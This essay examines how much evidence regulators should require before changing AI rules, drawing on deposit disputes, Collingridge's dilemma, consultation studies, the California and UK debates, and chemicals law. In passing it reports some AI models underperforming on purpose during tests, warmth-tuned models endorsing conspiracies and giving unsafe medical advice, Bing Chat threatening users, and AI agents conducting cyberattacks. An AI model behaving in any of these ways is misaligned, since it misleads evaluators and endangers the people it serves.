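# How much evidence regulators need before changing the rules for AI

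## What an evidence threshold is, and why evidence of harm comes late

An evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence that a regulator requires before it adopts, changes or lifts a rule. Every regulator has one, written or not. An agency that demands clinical trials before a drug goes on sale sets a high threshold for permission, while a city that closes a restaurant after one bad inspection sets a low threshold for intervention.

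Governments are now working out their evidence thresholds for artificial intelligence. This is hard because developers release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) within weeks or months of one another, while evidence of how those models affect people, jobs or computer security takes years to gather. A government advised to wait for evidence therefore has to ask what evidence it needs, from whom and by when.

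### The parts of a threshold

A dispute over a rental deposit in Britain shows on a small scale how an evidence threshold works. Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord wants to keep £300 of the deposit for a stained carpet. The tenant says the stain was already there. An adjudicator working for a deposit protection scheme has to decide.

According to SafeDeposits Scotland's *A guide to deposits, disputes and damages*, the scheme keeps the disputed sum, here £300, until the adjudicator decides. This is a starting rule, a rule that sets what people may do while the evidence is still incomplete.

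The burden of production is the duty to supply the evidence. Here the landlord must send in the tenancy agreement, the inventory and the receipts, and the adjudicator will not gather evidence for the landlord.

The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The landlord bears this burden too, and *An Adjudicator's Glossary of Terms* (mydeposits, 2021) gives the reason: the deposit legally belongs to the tenant, so whoever wants to take it must prove the claim. If the photographs are too dark to show when a carpet stain appeared, the adjudicator must give the money to the tenant under the rule in the Deposit Protection Service's *Common misunderstandings and misconceptions*. The tenant does not have to prove that they kept the carpet clean.

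Lawyers often use "burden of proof" for both of the two duties, as New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains. It helps to keep them apart, because a rule can assign them to different people and because they can shift from one person to another. In a dispute over unpaid rent, for instance, the deposit schemes expect the tenant to prove payment, presumably because the tenant has the bank statements.

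The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be for the side with the burden of persuasion to win. Deposit adjudicators use the balance of probabilities, which means the landlord's version must be more likely than not. Criminal courts use "beyond a reasonable doubt", which EBSCO's reference article *Burden of proof* puts at roughly 90–95% certainty. A landlord whose story is 70% likely to be true would keep the £300 but lose a prosecution for criminal damage based on the same photographs.

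With AI, one government may let developers release any model until officials show that it is dangerous, while another may block release until the developer shows that the model is safe. When evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model, the two governments will reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Someone who asks a government to wait for more evidence, without saying how much would be enough, has put the burden of persuasion on the government but has not specified the standard of proof. A law can also combine the two approaches by requiring developers to test their models and hand over the results, while still leaving the government to justify any restriction.

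### Harm evidence, capability evidence and forecasts

Regulators can draw on three kinds of evidence. Harm evidence comes from records or studies of damage that has already happened. Capability evidence comes from tests of what an AI model can do, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Forecasts are estimates, often with probabilities, of capabilities or harms that do not exist yet.

The fullest survey of all three is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the report, harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security now have solid empirical support, but researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

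Cyberattacks show the difference between harm evidence and capability evidence. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, which is harm evidence. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That is capability evidence, and it would count even if no criminal had ever used the agent. Decisions about biological weapons have had to rely on capability evidence alone. Although they had no attack to point to, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon.

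Capability evidence is available at or before release, but tests predict behaviour in the world poorly. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats it as a main source of policymakers' uncertainty. Many benchmarks overstate how useful a model will be in practice, while others miss dangers. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models also perform below their ability when tested. A regulator who distrusts such tests will naturally prefer evidence of harm, but has to wait longer for it.

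### From a new capability to a new rule

A harm has to pass through several stages before it can support a rule. The first is release and uptake, since a model that nobody uses harms almost nobody. AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Wide use also makes rare harms easier to detect. A bad effect that occurs in one user in 100,000 will probably go unnoticed in a trial with 10,000 people, but it would affect 7,000 people among 700 million users.

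The harm may then be instant, like a fraudulent payment, or it may build up. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. Nobody can know whether years of such use do lasting damage until those years have passed, and Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows users over time.

Detection, the next stage, can be fast. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities on its own. About two months later, in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release, according to a count by Luke Emberson in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Much of that spike probably reflects defenders finding and fixing flaws, so it is more a visible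 effect than a harm. The spike was visible because the software industry already kept a public register of vulnerabilities. No comparable register exists for AI-assisted scams, blackmail or fake intimate images. Cases are well documented, but three years after ChatGPT's release, Bengio and colleagues could find only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. Laws that require developers to report incidents aim partly to fill this gap.

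Attribution means showing that AI caused the damage and identifying which AI it was. A fraud victim rarely knows whether a model wrote the message that deceived them. Even when a model clearly did, responsibility is spread across the company that trained it, the firm that built the application and the person who typed the request, and the records that would settle the question are mostly private. The length of this stage is the hardest to estimate because it depends so much on who will share their records.

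Researchers then need time to study the effects, as the research on jobs illustrates. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists still disagreed about what would follow. Summarising the research also takes time. The February 2026 safety report covers evidence published before December 2025.

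Rulemaking comes last. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period, and the final text has a chapter on general-purpose models that the Commission's draft lacked. Lawmakers amended the Act again in 2026.

Better figures for these stages would help. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots that run on general-purpose models, proposes tracking how long incidents take to reach the authorities and how long institutions take to respond. These measures still need to be tested in pilot projects. For now, a rough estimate has to do. If the early evidence on jobs took three years, and a law then took as long as the AI Act, the rule would come more than six years after the capability. The stages can overlap, though, because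 legislators can start drafting before the studies are finished.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto) found that the average gap between flagship releases across seven major AI developers fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. The 23 releases in that half-year come to about one per company every eight weeks. The top-ranked model also changes often. On the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the top-ranked model would change about two dozen times during a legislative process as long as the AI Act's.

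These figures somewhat exaggerate the regulator's problem, because many releases are small updates or cheaper versions. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes how Google released fast, low-cost models while its flagship, due in June, had still not appeared in early September. Short leads can also mean that several companies are close together, rather than that progress is rapid.

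Whether a finding about one model holds for the next matters more. Findings of harm tend to hold for longer than findings of safety. If a cheap image generator lets teenagers make fake nude pictures of classmates, a better generator will too unless someone adds a safeguard. But a careful study showing that a 2024 model could not help a novice make a pathogen is very weak evidence that a 2026 model can't. A regulator who waits for studies may therefore be reassured by results that no longer apply.

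### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their effects accumulates. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm, while those who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful and later hard to remove. The report does not recommend either approach.

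The risk of acting too early gets too little attention, partly because people confuse it with a false alarm, which means restricting something safe. A rule can come too early even when the danger is real. Several governments impose extra duties on developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. The concern behind those rules may have been sound, but the measure began to go out of date within a few years, after companies had arranged their compliance around it.

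The opposite error is missed danger, which means permitting something harmful, and waiting does not always reduce the risk of it. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma partly to gaps in scientific understanding and partly to what developers know and outsiders do not. Research may eventually close the scientific gaps, but waiting alone won't tell a government what developers already know, such as what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how their models scored on internal tests.

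Some experts think this problem is overstated. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI policy, one respondent called the claim that regulation must lag behind innovation an old argument and "not universally true". On this view, regulation sets out what a society values, and new technologies have to conform to it. The argument is strong for rules that do not depend on the technology. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not a chatbot wrote the letter, and nobody needs a study to keep it illegal. The argument is weaker where the regulator must decide which models to test or what safeguards to demand.

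### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The problem is older than AI. Legal scholars call the failure of law to keep up with technology the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses it alongside an argument from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

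Collingridge's example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the car's design and use would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but change is very hard because roads, suburbs and whole industries depend on the car. In July 1908, according to Hansard (1908), the British MP Harold Cox complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces, and asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. Parliament therefore had evidence of harm, but it concerned the harms that were easiest to see at the time, which supports Collingridge's point.

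Collingridge still thought control was possible. He argued that since people cannot predict, they should favour decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, and they should keep alternatives available. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have said what monitoring the air for exhaust fumes was worth. Under complete ignorance, Croy adds, there is no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. But he argues that ignorance is seldom complete. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908. Much the same holds for the successor to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use.

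The record since 1980 gives some support to Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies controlled many risks well. They did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with a known pollutant from a new kind of factory. They also did well where engineers could build precaution into a few facilities, as in nuclear power. They struggled with newly discovered ways that harm occurs, with risks that depend on how people react to an invention, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI presents at least the last two problems.

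Even the successes often began late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, for example, and cleaned them up afterwards. In the article, this counts as a success only where the environment does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. For AI, whether that condition holds varies by risk. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers when a problem appears, but it cannot recall published weights, the trained numbers that anyone can then download and run.

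## How "wait for evidence" is argued in AI consultations

Governments usually consult before they regulate. They publish a proposal or a list of questions, and companies, academics, charities and members of the public reply. In consultations on AI, and in related open letters and speeches, some of those who reply ask the government to wait for evidence.

People who ask regulators to wait for evidence can mean different things. Some have seen no harm. Others accept that harm is possible but do not know how much AI adds to existing risks, or think the science is too young to guide a law. Others doubt that the proposed remedy works, or fear that a rule written now will be hard to correct later. Evidence that settles one of these objections often leaves the others unanswered. For example, a study proving that chatbots help fraudsters would answer someone who doubts the harm, but not someone who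 doubts the remedy.

### What the request can mean

The simplest argument for waiting is that no harm has appeared. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 1047, a state bill on the most expensive AI models. They argued there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this letter and a similar statement by Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics. Helberg saw no massive evidence of discrimination by AI and called action against it "a solution in search of a problem".

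Helberg's objection had an answer, because the 2025 edition of Bengio's international report already treated bias as an established harm, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Lofgren's objection is harder to answer, because the evidence of harm she found lacking would have to come from a catastrophe. A writer for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that ideally nobody will ever have that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues reply that we do not need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The comparison is limited, since physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has one as good for AI. But it does show that a reasonable regulator can accept theory and evidence of capabilities as well as evidence of harm. A lack of recorded harms is also weak evidence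 of safety where nobody is recording them.

A more demanding version concerns marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Its best-known advocate is Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) points out that laws already govern every computer system, and that governments developed these laws over decades as each generation of computers raised new worries. He would add to them only once we understand the marginal risks of AI. Otherwise, he argues, governments will spend their effort on the wrong problems and may weaken security, as he thinks they did when they tried to put backdoors into phones and encryption.

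Casado also gives examples of false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies have since sold far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Others warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful example. His firm, a16z, argues in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection law should apply to people who use AI to break the law, and that legislators should add targeted rules where those laws fall short.

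Casado defines marginal risk unusually narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. Bommasani and colleagues use the ordinary meaning and ask whether AI presents risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. A model that lets one fraudster do the work of fifty adds a great deal of risk in the ordinary sense, but perhaps none in Casado's, because fraud is an old class of risk.

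The two definitions also call for different evidence. Under the ordinary definition, a researcher could give two groups of novices the same dangerous task, let one group use the internet and the other the internet plus the model, and compare how far each gets. Under Casado's, lawyers would have to look for harms that existing law does not cover. He does not say how large a difference between the groups, or how wide a gap in the law, would be enough to justify changing the rules.

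If researchers use only the previous model as the baseline, each new model may appear to add little risk. But ten successive models that each raise a novice's chance of success by a tenth would together multiply it by about 2.6.

A request to wait for evidence can also rest on the state of the science. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) because there are no past data to calibrate the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not act on such speculative estimates. The point is serious because forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record to check their estimates against, as weather forecasters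 do when they count how often it rained on days they gave a 70% chance of rain.

Narayanan also co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) with Rishi Bommasani and fifteen other researchers. They ask for a high standard of proof before "highly committal policy", which implies that a cheap or easily reversed rule needs less. A track record would meet their standard, such as tests that had correctly predicted how models behaved in use. They also propose four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions that might arise.

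Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". For example, they ask what would count as reaching the first milestone if not the public database classifying AI risks that already existed when the article came out. The complaint is fair, because if nobody can tell when a milestone has been reached, a government could wait for it forever.

Another reason given for waiting is doubt about the remedy. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a consultation response from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers wrote that they did not want to act before they understood both the risks and the "appropriate mitigations". Better evidence of harm will not satisfy someone with this worry. They need trials of the remedy that show, for instance, whether a safeguard stops a determined attacker and how much it burdens honest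 users. Much of this evidence comes from governments that regulate early, so there will be little to learn from if every government waits.

The last version of the argument is that early rules lock in mistakes. DSIT warned that premature action would leave Britain "unable to adapt quickly to emerging risks", which is Collingridge's worry about decisions that are hard to correct. The ageing thresholds for training computation are one example. Bommasani and colleagues agree that early choices last, but argue that leaving a technology alone can also lock in mistakes, because the internet's early technical decisions persisted even as new risks emerged. More research on harm will not settle this disagreement. Legislators can address it in how they write the rule, for instance by including an expiry date or letting the regulator change the threshold, and someone who still objects to such a rule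 probably has another reason.

### Biased evidence and the tobacco precedent

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence that accumulates while a government waits is biased, so a regulator who relies on it will systematically overlook certain problems.

Part of the bias comes from what companies disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Other researchers could have learned from such a report, but Microsoft had little reason to write one.

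Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, and anyone can check the result. But models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and concepts they associate with different people. A regulator who counts only what is easy to test will conclude that the problem is mostly solved. The evidence also depends on where the research is done. Most of it comes from a few countries, where researchers tend to study fairness in terms of race and gender, but in India, caste, religion and 22 official languages matter as well.

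A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The paper's sharpest criticism concerns industry money in AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and most computer science academics have at some point taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues compare this with the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science and insisted that there was not yet enough evidence to act. They also print three unlabelled quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor who testified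 to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from Lofgren's letter.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others included founders of Databricks and World Labs. Its authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Casado has been more open about his position. At a conference covered by Fortune (2024), he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias in the SB 1047 debate. "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, adding that he had been driving it.

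These criticisms give a regulator good reason to ask who produced a piece of evidence and who paid for it, but they don't show that those who ask for evidence are wrong. Tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all turned out to be real dangers, and Casper and colleagues chose them with hindsight. To learn whether a demand for more evidence is a warning sign, we would also need cases where industry made the same demand and the alarm was false. GPT-2 may be one. Advocates of regulation can also be biased, and Casado complains of well-funded organisations on that side. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one group.

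The tobacco precedent suggests it is more useful to ask whether the people calling for evidence already have it. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign to delay action on smoking in the 1960s and 1970s. He later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, but the risk of delay is obvious when the party demanding proof also controls the research.

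In their main proposal, Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to test and report, because the rule produces the missing evidence. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. On this view, "wait for evidence" is a poor objection to any rule whose purpose is to collect evidence. The argument doesn't settle how much a process rule costs. Casper and colleagues consider that cost a minor problem, but smaller developers may not.

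### Where the two sides have converged

The disagreement has narrowed since 2024. By July 2025 all seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation, and they disclosed their own ties to companies. Their recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 evidence-seeking goals that Casper and colleagues had proposed five months earlier. Some of the change came from direct discussion, since Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and his co-author Dawn Song for talking with them.

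The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis. Bommasani and his co-authors still focus on marginal risk and want strong evidence before governments restrict what developers may release. Casper and colleagues want process rules immediately and care less about measuring marginal risk first.

### California: from a veto to a transparency law

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them, and would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, and he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

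In the same month as his request for evidence, Newsom asked three academics to report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Their team published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. Li and four colleagues on the report had also written the 2024 article. She was a founder of World Labs and one of the five whose company ties Casper and colleagues had criticised, but the report's title page gives only her post at Stanford. Even if her interest in the company influenced the report, it did not argue for doing nothing.

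Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill, but they reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine has often given priority to randomised trials. The science of AI is too immature for that, so they would also use historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

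The report also lists what had changed since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk level as medium for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity, and for models acting without human oversight. In the same month Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The case for concern about weapons grew even between the draft and the final report.

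Nearly all of this was capability evidence from the companies' own reports, and none of it showed that a model had caused casualties. A legislator who shared Lofgren's objection could still have said in June 2025 that models had not caused mass deaths, but one who accepted capability evidence would have seen the situation change within nine months.

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it omits the earlier bill's ban on risky releases. Both the evidence and the proposed rule had changed since the veto. Because SB 53 requires much less of developers, a governor could consistently have vetoed the first bill and signed the second even without new evidence. Supporters of the veto can say that a year's wait produced a better law. Critics can answer that California could have adopted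 the transparency rules in 2024, since the case for them never depended on the missing evidence.

### The United Kingdom: from evidence to access

Unusually, Britain's Conservative government conceded in its February 2024 consultation response that a law would be needed. Ministers wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured", and that Britain would do so "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Until then, they would rely on existing regulators and voluntary commitments by companies. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promised not to "rush to regulate".

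The best case for this policy is that Britain was using the time to learn. The government had set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test the most powerful models. It also listed questions for countries to settle, including how to divide legal liability among the companies in a supply chain and how to handle the open release of the most powerful systems. It said countries would want binding rules if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially and voluntary measures proved inadequate to the risk.

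But the government did not say how anyone would know that understanding had matured, who would decide, or by when. It had already gathered the evidence on one point. DSIT concluded that general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any single regulator's remit, and illustrated the gap with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates against a candidate because the tool uses a foundation model that a foreign company trained on skewed employment data. The law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, and sometimes the maker of the tool, but probably not the company that built the model. a16z counts this kind of gap in existing law as a reason for new rules.

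Labour took office in July 2024. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues thought that a draft law might appear within a few months, but none had become law by late 2026. When a parliamentarian asked for a timetable in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave none, but promised action "where evidence suggests that further action is necessary". In the same reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he announced a plan to criminalise "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The government was ready to adopt a substantive rule for a narrow product with visible victims, but it did not describe what evidence would be enough for frontier models.

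In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be sufficient, and that any new measures would be evidence-based and focused on identified risks, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By then OpenAI itself was backing binding UK requirements for the few organisations that develop the most capable models, and a parliamentary committee on human rights had called for a wide-ranging AI bill.

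Within weeks the argument had moved away from evidence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan told an audience at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban. By then there was also more evidence of harm, including reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

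The clearest change came on 6 December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used a BBC interview to reject calls for a frontier AI law. He argued that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed one, that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

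Reynolds was not disputing AI's dangers, so further study of them could not answer his objection. His interview came shortly after the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. By then, the AI Security Institute had also found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. The evidence relevant to his objection is commercial, namely whether developers have withheld or delayed models in places that impose legal duties, such as the European Union, and for how long. The Labour MP Liam Byrne thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

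Reynolds may be right. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and companies might well decide it is not worth the trouble. But if he is, the same problem existed when ministers were promising to act on evidence, and evidence alone would never have been enough.

Constantin also mentions reports that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. If the officials are right, Britain gets some of its best evidence about dangerous capabilities partly because it has not made testing compulsory. A government in that position can keep learning about the risks, but it may lose access to new evidence if it acts on what it learns.

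### Open-weight models in the US and guardrails in Australia

Two other cases show how much depends on what happens during the wait. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, reported on AI models whose weights anyone can download. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government not to restrict these models for now, but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Six months later Donald Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report. Casper and colleagues warned that this might also permanently stall a proposed rule requiring developers to report on their models and computing power. Monitoring open models, unlike leaving them unrestricted, required staff, money and a willing administration.

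In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, recommended that the government pause them until it had finished reviewing gaps in existing law, which gave the proposed delay a clear end. But in December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and left the guardrails out.

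### What commenters actually cite

Most of the evidence about requests to wait comes from prominent letters and articles, which may not be typical. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked at what ordinary participants send to US federal agencies. They identified 40 dockets (the official files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that concerned AI and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. After removing comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, they had 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments. They tested a language model against documents they had marked up by hand, used it to extract every source the comments cited, and sorted the sources by type.

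Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare commenters as if their comments were the same length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In the ratios below, a business comment equals 1.

| Type of commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
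| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |

*The difference from businesses is not statistically significant.

Trade associations cited far more law than individual firms did, but about as much research. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour, in which firms submit comments based on informal sources and the associations that represent them argue from law and government documents.

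Preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 41.9% of the research articles that commenters cited. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but the differences between types of commenter disappeared once the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. Both those who want rules and those who want to wait may therefore be relying on unreviewed work. About 44% of the cited preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the newer ones may still do so.

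Tran and colleagues conclude that the low citation rate of businesses "conflicts deeply" with industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Their figures are consistent with that but do little to establish it. They counted citations without judging whether the sources were good or relevant, and a comment citing one careful trial may be worth more than one citing twenty weak sources. A company can also describe its own test results without citing anything. Websites were the largest category of source, but Tran and colleagues did not know what the websites contained, so a technical report and a marketing page may count the same.

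The business category is also broad. It can include firms that only use AI as well as those that develop it, and some of them may support regulation. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies a comment endorsed, so they cannot say whether the firms that asked for more evidence were the ones that supplied little. Firms can also have an innocent reason for citing less. If a product is allowed by default, those who want to restrict it usually have to produce the evidence, and a firm that thinks they have not done so may see no need to add references of its own.

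A better test would look at how people respond when offered the evidence they say they want. The Transformer writer argues that people who sincerely want evidence-based rules should name the findings that would trigger action, and that we should question the motives of those who refuse. Naming a threshold is hard in a young science, so refusal alone doesn't prove bad faith. But a firm would be much harder to defend if it refused to name one, kept its own test results private and opposed any duty to publish them. Researchers could code the same 2,664 comments for all three behaviors.

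## Who must prove what in chemicals regulation

The United States and the European Union chose opposite starting rules for who must provide evidence about a chemical's safety. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a chemical already in use stayed on the market unless the government proved that it posed an unreasonable risk. Under the EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company must register safety data before it may sell a chemical.

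### The American starting rule

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals such as solvents, flame retardants and plastic additives. About 62,000 of them were already on the market when the law took effect, and companies could keep making and selling them. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA therefore had both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

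EPA also struggled to obtain evidence. Before it could make a company test a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment, and then write a full regulation. It often lacked the data to show either. In the law's first three decades, it required tests on only about 200 chemicals.

For a new chemical, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production. It did not have to run any tests first, and it could go ahead if EPA did nothing. In 2005 EPA officials estimated that only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data.

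### How courts defined enough evidence

Two cases under related laws shaped what American courts expect from regulators. The first concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued.

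In January 1975 three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, overturned the rule. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they wanted proof that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. Such proof was hard to get because people also absorb lead from food, water and old paint.

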